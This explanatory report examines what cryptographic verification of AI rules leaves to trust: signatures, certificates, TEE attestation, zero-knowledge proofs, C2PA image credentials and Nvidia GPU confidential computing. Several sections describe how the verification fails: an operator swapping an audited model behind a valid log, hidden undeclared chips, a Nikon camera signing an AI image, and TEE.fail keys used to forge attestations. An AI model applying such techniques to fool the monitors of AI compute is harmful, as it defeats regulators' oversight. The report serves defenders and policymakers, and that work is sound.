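# Who must still be trusted when AI rules are verified by cryptography

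## What signatures, attestations and proofs establish, and what they assume

Governments that want to enforce rules on artificial intelligence need to check what AI companies and data centres do. Inspectors can visit and employees can give evidence, but much of what matters happens inside chips, where nobody can watch it. Many proposals therefore rely on cryptography, the mathematics that lets one party check a digital record made by another. The prover, usually an AI developer or data centre operator, makes a claim about its AI system or chips, and the verifier checks that claim. Such schemes let the verifier depend less on the prover, but make it depend more on chipmakers, organisations that certify keys, the people who guard those keys, and auditors. Residual trust is whatever the verifier must still take on someone's word after every cryptographic check has passed.

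Suppose a company tells a regulator that its data centre of 10,000 AI chips runs only one approved model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a study from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses much the same example. The company sends a signed report, and the regulator's software finds the signature valid.

The report could be false even if nobody broke the cryptography. An employee with access to the signing key, or a thief with a copy of it, could have signed an invented report. The operator could have swapped the model and left the logging software in place. The chipmaker could have certified a key that isn't in any chip, or an auditor could have approved the wrong file. Every line of the report could also be true while a second model runs on machines the report leaves out.

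Signatures, attestations and proofs also assume that the mathematics behind them is sound, which is less certain than it was. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. A regulator can respond to a broken algorithm by requiring a better one, but the employee, the chipmaker and the auditor must still be trusted.

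Security engineers call all these parties "trusted", a word that misleads outsiders. In *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook, Anderson adopts the definition of the US National Security Agency (NSA): a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example of someone trusted but not trustworthy is an NSA employee caught selling keys to a foreign diplomat. Calling a chipmaker trusted therefore means that it could break the guarantee. A signature gives no evidence of how likely it is to do so. In *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the internet's technical standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues similarly describe trust as a choice, and trustworthiness as a quality of the other system that one can consider when making that choice.

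### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, written H(m) for a file m. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that, for the hash functions it approves, it be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output or two inputs that give the same output. Changing even one of a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, produces an entirely different hash. A matching hash proves that a file is identical, bit for bit, to the one originally hashed. Relying on the match assumes that the original file was the right one and that the hash covered everything that matters. Gloria Z points out that a careless rule for hashing weights, such as one that leaves their order unspecified, could allow two models with quite different properties to share a hash even if the hash function itself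 is secure.

A commitment is a published hash that fixes data so that others can check them later. The prover publishes H(m), the hash of the data m, and anyone can recompute it once the prover reveals m. If m is easy to guess, the prover first mixes in a random number so that outsiders cannot find m by trying candidates.

Anthropic (2026) has already published a large set of commitments in its ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its models. On 2 November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. The details stay secret until the disclosure period ends. When they are published, if they match the hash, Anthropic has not altered them since publishing it. The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day on which it computed or listed the hash. Outsiders who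 saved a copy of the page can be sure that the hash was listed by the day they saved it, but they must trust Anthropic about any earlier date. A commitment also does not show that the data are true, since a company can commit to a false log.

### Signatures, certificates and revocation

To sign digitally, a party needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing software combines the hash of a report with the private key to produce a signature. The verifier checks the signature against the report and the public key, and the check passes only if the matching private key signed that exact report.

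A valid signature proves which key signed a report. Relying on it assumes that only the right people could use that key, and it does not show whether the report is true. The risk lies with the key holders, meaning every person or organisation able to make the key sign something, whether by right, by theft or under orders. They can include whoever made the key. NIST notes that a party that generates a key pair for someone else knows the private key, and that the owner must trust that party not to impersonate them.

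Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator whose regulator requires it to run a particular audited model. The operator's log is signed and tamper-evident, but every field in it comes from the software whose integrity is in question. If the operator secretly substitutes another model or disables a safety filter, the log will still be well formed and its signatures valid.

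A key must also be tied to a name, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, as NIST observes, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a key, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). Another certificate covers the CA's own key, and the chain continues up to a root key that nobody else certifies. The verifier's software accepts the root because it appears on a trust list of authorities that the software recognises.

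When the whole chain is valid, the verifier knows that each authority vouched for the next key, down to the signer's. The verifier still assumes that every authority identified its applicants properly and guarded its own key. It also assumes that the right people control the trust list, since anyone who can add a root to the list can issue certificates that the software will accept.

Because keys leak and authorities make mistakes, issuers can revoke a certificate by announcing that it should no longer be trusted. Revocation works only if verifiers check for it. A clean result proves that the issuer had not revoked the certificate when it last published its list. The check assumes that someone would have discovered a stolen key and told the issuer, and that the issuer would have acted. Gloria Z expects people to ignore revocations, or replace real checks with empty ones, because the process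 is tedious. On this account, an adversary would look for such lapses first.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Sokolov's operator could cheat because it controlled the software that wrote the log. Attestation moves the signing into the chip. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to protect code and data from whoever runs the machine. In a common design, the hardware encrypts the area's memory with a key that no software on the machine can read. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their processors, and Nvidia offers a comparable mode on its AI chips.

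As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next stage before handing over control, and the hardware folds that hash into a register:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that loads later can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value without breaking the hash function.

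The verifier then sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together and returns this signed report, called an attestation, with certificates that lead up to the manufacturer's root. Nvidia's H100 does this with an identity key unique to each chip. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurement with a reference value, the known hash of the approved software.

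Sokolov ran this exchange on a workstation with an emulated security chip, which also signed a hash of the AI system's recorded output. An honest report passed. When the register held a different model hash, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched. An old report failed against a new nonce, and a forged output failed when paired with a genuine report. The test shows that the protocol can detect these substitutions. Because it used an emulated chip and a stand-in value instead of a real model's hash, it gives no evidence about how well actual hardware resists attack.

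A successful attestation check proves that a key certified by the manufacturer signed the measurement after the verifier sent its nonce. It assumes that the key has never left a genuine chip, that the chip measured the software accurately, and that the measured software does what the rule requires.

The first of these assumptions starts in the factory. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the chip and copy them in. According to Birkholz and colleagues, such a key must exist unencrypted at some point, and the keys that protect the transfer need secure handling too, which requires more keys. This regress has to stop at a root of trust, the key or component that starts a chain of checks and that nothing else in the chain checks. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without having the chip.

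A hash also reveals nothing about what the measured software does. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind several attestation standards, acknowledges that a software hash is meaningful only when something real, such as an audit, backs it. If the code is secret, an auditor can inspect it and tie the findings to its hash. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, the verifier then needs only the hash to connect an attested output with the audit. The verifier must also trust the auditor.

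Regulators cannot yet count on getting attestation reports from the largest AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models once they are in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document running their models with attestation, and that Google sells attested virtual machines but does not extend attestation to its Gemini service. The survey attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology exists.

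### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof takes the chip out of the argument. It shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its inputs. For an AI model, the company might prove this statement:

I know weights w such that H(w) = c, and the model with weights w, given the question x, produces the answer y.

The regulator has x, y and c, a commitment to the approved model, but never sees w. The mathematics makes it infeasible to construct an acceptable proof of a false statement, no matter what hardware the company used or who made that hardware.

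Such a proof establishes that y follows from x and the weights behind c. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which designs an auditing system around these proofs, states that the verifier still relies on the soundness of the cryptography and on the link between the proof and the real artefact. In the regulator's case, that link is the claim that c belongs to the model that inspectors approved and that customers use. A company could prove that it ran the approved weights correctly and still serve its customers another model.

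Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which participants generate public parameters from secret random numbers. They must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The auditing design requires any such setup to be observable by outsiders, and it treats the proof software as trusted code.

The obstacle is the added computation, which Gloria Z says slows a model in use by several orders of magnitude. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that TEEs are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor, while zero-knowledge proofs avoid that trust but require much more computation. It also describes methods that need less computation. Several providers can repeat the same computation and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one of them is honest. Alternatively, a verifier can check statistical fingerprints of a model's internal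 activity, but this establishes only likelihood, whereas a proof would give near-certainty.

### Six questions to put to any scheme

Critics say that cryptographic verification only shifts trust elsewhere, and Sokolov concedes this for attestation. Six questions help identify who or what must now be trusted.

1. What exactly is the claim? "This chip loaded software with this hash after noon" is much narrower than "this data centre ran only the approved model", and a regulator may receive evidence for the narrow claim under a heading that promises the broad one.

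2. Who made the key, and who can use it? The answer has to include those who can give the key holder orders. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that an unexplained hash is worthless if a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software.

3. Who vouches for it? Besides the CA and the keeper of the trust list, somebody supplies the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues note that this is typically a manufacturer, as is the party that vouches for the chip. A regulator that leaves the checking to an outside service must trust that service too.

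4. Who has physical access? Possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may sensibly trust a chip on its own premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. In the regulator's case, the company under inspection has the chips in its own building.

5. Who would notice a failure and withdraw the key? If the verifier files attestations where nobody reads them, the Trusted Computing Group warns, they do nothing for security.

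6. What lies outside the claim? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into two jobs: confirming that declared uses of AI chips are as the prover describes them, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Success at the latter is completeness, the property that the declared chips and workloads are all that exist. An attestation from one virtual machine cannot supply it, because the same computer can start another virtual machine that reports to nobody. Gloria Z works out what a small omission could amount to. If each of the 10,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% of them would reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty on AI, in under four months.

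## Checking signed images and AI outputs

Some cameras, phones and AI services already sign the pictures they produce, so most people will first encounter cryptographic evidence about AI through images. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential or manifest, to an image, video, sound recording or document.

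C2PA (2025) states that a credential does not indicate whether the record is true. A successful check means that the record is well formed, that nobody has altered it since signing, and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trust list. A newspaper or court that wants to conclude more, such as that a camera took the picture, has to trust several companies.

### From the camera or AI service to the screen

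Suppose a newspaper receives a photograph of a flooded town with a credential from a camera. When the photographer pressed the shutter, the camera's software wrote a manifest of assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the camera model, the time and any edits. Every manifest must include a list of actions ("created", "cropped") and a hash that ties the manifest to this file. The camera then signed the manifest. Here the newspaper is trusting the camera's maker, because only the maker's engineering ensures that the signed data came from the sensor.

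When an AI service makes the picture, the viewer must trust the AI company instead of a camera maker. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, requires a generator to record that a trained model created the file. The company runs the model, writes that statement and controls the signing key, so no independent party witnesses any of it. Still, a company gains little by falsely labelling files as its own AI output, and such a label is fairly good evidence that the file passed through its service.

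The bigger weakness is that many images carry no signed credential. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only 18% of the AI image generators surveyed used C2PA-style labels. Anyone can also strip a manifest from a file, and many social media platforms do so routinely when they resize pictures. A missing credential leaves a picture's origin unresolved (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

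The private key sits in the device or on the company's servers. For a camera or phone, the key holders may include the owner.

A certificate authority vouches for the key. It examines evidence about the product, then issues a certificate that records a security level, C2PA's grade for how well the product protects its key and the data it signs. At this step the newspaper trusts the authority, but authorities sometimes fail to protect their own keys. For example, Helme (2026) recovered several of one authority's private keys in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*.

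C2PA decides which authorities belong on its trust list. Any authority that meets its published policy can join, and the blogger Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the list. C2PA is not independent of the companies that make signing products. Sony, which makes signing cameras, co-chairs C2PA's steering committee as of December 2026, according to the cameras' product page, *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

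Signing certificates expire, so someone who checks an old photograph needs evidence that the camera signed it while the certificate was still valid. A timestamp authority provides that evidence. The signing software sends the authority a hash, and the authority adds the current time, signs both, and returns them. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for timestamp authorities. Anyone who checks the photograph trusts them to keep accurate clocks and to refuse to backdate timestamps.

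Finally, the newspaper opens the photograph in a validator, the software that runs the checks and displays a result. The newspaper relies on the validator's developers to run every check and choose the right trust list, and developers do not all choose the same one. On 1 January 2026 C2PA froze an interim list from its early years in favour of one with stricter requirements. C2PA's public Verify tool was still using the interim list after the freeze, according to *Trust lists*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative.

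Google Messages now lets Android users press and hold a picture to see how it was made. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, cautions that the feature shows only the history attached to the file, not whether the picture is real.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found that one shooting mode accepted picture data from outside the camera, which the camera then signed as its own photograph. He first did this with a picture from a camera that had no certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, he later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

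The file was signed with a genuine Nikon key that had a genuine certificate. Nobody stole a key or broke the signature scheme. But the signature falsely implied that the picture came from the camera's sensor. Only Nikon could guarantee that link, and its firmware had a flaw.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*). Sources disagree about when it did so. PetaPixel treated the revocation as done in September, while *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of C2PA, dates it to November. Nikon may have revoked the certificates over several weeks. At least some revocations seem to have come early, since PetaPixel reported soon after the notice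 that Horshack's images failed validation if the user forced the software to check the certificate's status.

The validators could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but the check was off by default, and few users would have turned it on. With the check off, the validators went on accepting the forgery. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to change the default, which Nikon could not do itself. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

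Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the signed AI image with two certified validators. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The withdrawal also hurt honest photographers. Nikon's notice warned them that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) mentions in passing that the service was still offline in August 2026, a year after its launch.

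### Why validators skip the revocation check

Part of the explanation is that C2PA deliberately allows manifests to go on validating indefinitely, even after the issuer revokes the certificate. It recommends that signing software request the certificate's status from the certificate authority at the time of signing and store the signed response in the manifest. Together with a timestamp, the stored response lets someone confirm years later that the certificate was good when the file was signed. The Content Authenticity Initiative accordingly tells developers that validators do not need to look up revocation online when someone views a file. Google's validator code likewise treats one stored "good" response as enough.

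This works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, because pictures taken before the theft stay valid. It works badly when the fault was there from the beginning, as it was with Nikon. Someone who forged a picture before the withdrawal could have obtained a genuine "good" answer that day, and the stored answer would stay good forever. Only a fresh look-up would reveal the withdrawal.

Golaszewski and colleagues consider the design a mistake. C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy, and the only method it permits is to ask the authority about a particular certificate, which can reveal what a viewer is looking at. C2PA forbids the older method, in which the authority publishes a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists protect privacy much better because everyone downloads the same list, whichever picture they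 have opened. They also argue that optional checking undermines everything else, because an adversary with a compromised key can sign whatever they like.

C2PA inherited this weakness from older systems. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) recounts that web browsers long treated revocations as advisory. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, added revocation checks to the download tool curl only in its 26.10 release, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*, expects them in the OpenSSL cryptography library in 2027. A regulator should not assume that a validator checks for revocation, and can test it with a file whose certificate the issuer has revoked, such as Horshack's pug image.

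### The 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski's team came mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It included Neal Krawetz, a prominent critic of C2PA, and an NSA employee. The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. It also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In such an analysis, researchers model a protocol mathematically and use software to search for ways an attacker could make honest parties reach different conclusions.

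The team judged C2PA against five security goals:

- Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the credential.
- Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the file, except in regions that the signer left unprotected.
- Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- Validator consistency: validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a credential is valid.
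- Strong file integrity: validators detect a change anywhere in the file.

C2PA promises only two of the five goals, claim integrity and weak file integrity. Golaszewski and colleagues added the other three because they consider them essential to any such system, so C2PA breaks no promise by missing those. They conclude that the specification and the certified products achieve none of the five. Their argument that C2PA misses the two goals it does promise is based on the unchecked revocations.

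The formal analysis found that an attacker can replace a signature's timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. The validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so an attacker using one could make a signature look newer than it is, but not older. That could still mislead a court that took the displayed date for the date of the photograph.

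The unprotected regions exist for privacy, so that a photographer can remove the location from a picture without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in such a region. The team changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. The newspaper in the earlier example could receive a genuine, validly signed photograph of a flood and print it with the name of the wrong town. The team proposes using additional signatures to handle deletions made for privacy.

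Validators also contradicted one another well beyond the Nikon image, sometimes about whether AI had made a picture. The reported causes are missing information, such as the specification version, and rules that leave developers too much freedom. A statement that a credential is valid is therefore incomplete unless it names the software that checked it.

Credentials can also stop validating over time. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA addresses expiry with a trusted timestamp, which someone can add after signing if the certificate has not yet expired. An archive that relies on signed files therefore has to track certificate expiry dates.

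C2PA presents its conformance programme as a way to hold product makers and certificate authorities accountable. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they comply. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on what makers report about their own products, that nobody examines how the product functions or reads its source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Both accounts could be accurate, since the agreement gives C2PA a remedy against a maker that lied but no way to detect the lie. Anyone relying on a certified product is therefore largely trusting the maker's own claims, which C2PA can penalise if they are found to be false.

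The team reports that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, incorporated some of their suggestions, though their summary does not list which ones. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### When a signature and a watermark disagree

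Because manifests are easy to lose, some AI companies also hide a watermark in the pixels, a faint pattern that software can detect. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest but often survives compression and screenshots. C2PA lets a watermark contain an identifier that a validator can use to retrieve a stored copy of a lost manifest.

Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image's manifest and watermark can both pass inspection while contradicting each other. They generated 500 images with an AI model and watermarked them. They gave some images a manifest that declared the AI origin, and others a manifest that described an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. The signatures on the misleading manifests were valid, and the watermark detector still identified the same images as AI-generated. The researchers knew of no deployed system that compared the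 two results. Their proposed audit does, and it correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including versions that were compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

The perfect score comes from favourable conditions, since the researchers had embedded the watermark themselves and knew exactly what to look for. They also signed with certificates they had made themselves. A validator checking the C2PA trust list would have marked those signatures as valid but not trusted, so a real forger would need editing software with a recognised certificate.

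The paper also overstates how much the specification allows. It describes the AI-origin field as optional, but C2PA requires software that creates a file to record the file's type of source. This requirement doesn't apply to software that opens an existing file for editing. The gap is therefore at the editing stage, where even software that follows the specification may be unable to determine where a picture came from.

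When two signals contradict each other, the contradiction does not show which one is wrong. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's AI detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool. Watermark checks can also miss AI images, because determined attackers can remove the watermarks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* sensibly treats disagreement between the two signals as a reason for a person to investigate.

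Watermarking also requires trust in whoever controls the detector. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can exploit a public detector, and they recommend extra safeguards before a company releases one. If a company keeps its detector private for this reason, everyone else has to trust the results it reports.

### Identity, control and the supporters' reply

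C2PA has also drawn objections over privacy and trust. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, examines who gains control over information about the people who make media. C2PA allows people and organisations to attach a verified identity to a file. Users can redact some details, such as location, but not others, and C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of potential harms that redacted information may remain accessible. The review also objects that the authorities on the trust list determine which signals count as trusted, and that the absence of a credential can itself reduce trust in a file. People may therefore doubt a genuine picture from a photographer who cannot get a certificate or does not want one.

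*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells an example from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name and email address when she installed it. She later wants to give reporters damning footage anonymously. WITNESS worries that the C2PA credential could expose her, even though she has not used AI.

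C2PA has partly addressed this. It says that since version 2.0, its core specification has identified the software or device that signs, and any statement about a person is optional. But being able to omit that statement does not help a filmmaker whose distributors insist on particular software. World Privacy Forum similarly warns that products may override C2PA's privacy guidance.

C2PA's supporters answer security criticisms by saying that certificates have worked for decades on the web and in signed PDF files, and that a badly built product is not a fault in the specification. They also point to the conformance programme, which World Privacy Forum did not review. The programme has a public registry of certified products and authorities, and each certificate includes a security level meant to show how far to rely on the signature. Young and colleagues say the programme has defined and enforced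 these levels since version 2.3, so that platforms can tell strong evidence from weak. They recommend that validators show the public only high-confidence results by default, and that maintainers update trust lists after security incidents.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so the concessions in Microsoft's report carry more weight. Young and colleagues accept that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results and that manufacturers need to build in secure hardware. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real.

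Secure hardware does not guarantee that a signed image is a real photograph either. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) describes how Google's Pixel Camera app was used to produce a valid credential for an AI-generated image, even though the app has the highest security level and the key never left the phone's secure chip. The level in a certificate reflects what the authority knew when it issued the certificate, so it does not show whether someone has since taken control of the phone.

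Manufacturers are adding further defences. Sony's cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional, to catch photographs of a screen. Apple announced in September 2026 that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign pixel data at the moment of capture. Gregory, who has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomes it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). These measures make forgery harder for outsiders, but they also make the verifier even more dependent on the manufacturer, which designs the sensor check, the signing system and the updates meant to repair both.

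### Laws and codes that rely on these labels

In January 2026, Young and colleagues expected legislation taking effect that year to require widespread use of provenance records, watermarks and similar methods, although regulators were still working out the details. The clearest case is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form but does not prescribe C2PA. A Code of Practice accompanies the rules. According to Masnick, the rules had led Anthropic to add watermarks to AI-generated text by August.

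A duty to label AI output is easier to verify than the history of a photograph. A regulator can generate samples with the service and check whether they have the label. It does not need to trust the company about those samples, though it must still assume that other customers get the same treatment. A court that accepts a credential as proof that a camera took a picture must trust everyone from the camera's maker to the developer of the validator.

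Before any law or policy relies on C2PA, Golaszewski and colleagues want validators to be required to check for revocation and give consistent results. They also want signing software to bind the timestamp securely and protect the whole file, and independent auditors to examine certified products. Until then, a law that treats a valid credential as proof of authenticity would accept fakes such as Horshack's pug image.

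## Checking attested computation

A Content Credential covers a single file, so a regulator that wants to know what software an AI data centre runs needs evidence from the chips. The main candidate is attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded. Gloria Z explains why this appeals to people who work on AI governance. A rule could require every request to a model to pass through approved software that applies safety filters and keeps an audit log. Attestation could then show that this software was running, without anyone having to read users' conversations. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services on TEEs, so regulators could build on products that companies make for commercial reasons.

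Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with protection on and off, on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed the models' answers by 1–3% when the software was well configured and by 30–40% when it was not. Training slowed by 10–13%. They measured only the effect on speed and assumed the protection was secure.

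### One attestation, step by step

Large AI models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that protects this work, but it requires a processor, such as one from Intel or AMD, that can run a confidential virtual machine. The AI software runs in this virtual machine, a TEE that simulates a whole computer, and sends work to the GPU over an encrypted link.

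Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the GPU's side works. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied Nvidia's H100 GPU in a server with AMD processors. One attestation goes like this:

1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the GPU. Only one security engine on the chip can read it.

2. When the GPU starts, unchangeable boot code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware and loads it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

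3. Checking software inside the virtual machine collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device identity key. Nvidia's driver supplies the three above them, which end at Nvidia's root. Because an attacker could have tampered with the driver, the software replaces that root with its own stored copy.

4. The software asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The image validators that accepted Horshack's pug left this step off by default.

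5. The software sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. As *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on protected processors and GPUs, describes, the report includes the nonce. It also holds 64 measurements, of components such as pieces of firmware and configurations, and it identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.

6. The software downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks the signature on them, and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

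7. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start accepting work.

Nvidia provides nearly everything in this exchange. It makes the key fused into the GPU, issues the certificates, answers the revocation query and publishes the reference values. Passing the check proves that a GPU Nvidia vouches for has loaded firmware Nvidia approves. No step in the exchange can verify how Nvidia made and guarded the fused key.

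The GPU's measurements describe its own firmware and settings. The regulator needs a second report, from the processor, for evidence about the AI software. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, calls the processor the trust anchor of the whole arrangement.

On an Intel processor, a small protected program supplied by Intel signs the virtual machine's measurements with an attestation key. A provisioning certification key, unique to that processor, signs the attestation key, and Intel certifies the provisioning key.

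AMD puts a separate security processor on the chip to sign reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version. Each chip holds a secret root seed, and hashing it repeatedly gives a chain of seeds, one for each version number. In simplified form:

seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

Each firmware version receives only its own seed, from which the chip derives the signing key. Newer firmware can compute older seeds by hashing, but older firmware cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to impersonate an updated chip, as long as the root seed stays secret.

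The two reports depend on each other. The software that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine, and a remote regulator can trust this software only because the processor's report includes a measurement of it. If the processor's report is false, a genuine GPU report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

### The parts that outsiders cannot inspect

Gu and colleagues could follow the exchange because Nvidia publishes the source code of its main driver and attestation tools. The GPU's firmware is closed, as are important parts of CUDA, the Nvidia software through which AI programs use the chip. The researchers had to study these closed parts by intercepting messages and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They could not determine which engine on the chip produces the attestation, because Nvidia staff identified one in a talk and the patents describe another. They point out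 that this doesn't affect security, since both engines are inside the part of the chip that everyone has to trust anyway.

Other closed parts matter more. A computer can configure a GPU through control registers, which are small memory locations. In confidential mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of them from the operator. The researchers tried to read the whole 16-megabyte range, about 4.2 million locations. With the mode on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia does not document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether these are harmless. They asked Nvidia what these registers are for and why they need to stay readable.

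They also identified six routes that data take between the processor and the GPU. The route for the driver's commands encrypted their contents but not the accompanying metadata. An operator could read that metadata and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this and their other findings to Nvidia. They could assess every route except CUDA's own, the one a regulator would care about most, which carries datasets, model weights and the programs that run on the GPU.

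They tested only one GPU at a time because their server did not support the protection across several, but the largest models need many. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. This study supports that view, because skilled researchers with the machine in front of them had to leave its central component marked "unknown". An auditor with access to Nvidia's designs could do better, but the regulator would then have to trust the auditor.

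### Physical access

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone who can open a server can extract secrets from its protected areas. They built the equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Reported attack times range from three to 15 minutes.

In the most serious result, the team extracted the provisioning certification key from a server with a 5th-generation Intel Xeon processor that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report of any measurement without running any protected software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel lists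 its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected.

The AMD result was narrower. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which breaks that program's secrecy. They did not obtain the key an AMD chip uses to sign its attestations.

After forging the Intel report, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to extract any key from Nvidia. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. As with the pug, every Nvidia signature was genuine, but the link between the signature and the machine was false.

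Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from, so a verifier that records identifiers would notice if one processor's key were used for hundreds of servers. To get past such a verifier, a company faking reports for 100 GPUs, at eight to a server, would need keys from 13 servers. At 15 minutes each, getting them would take a little over three hours once the equipment is ready.

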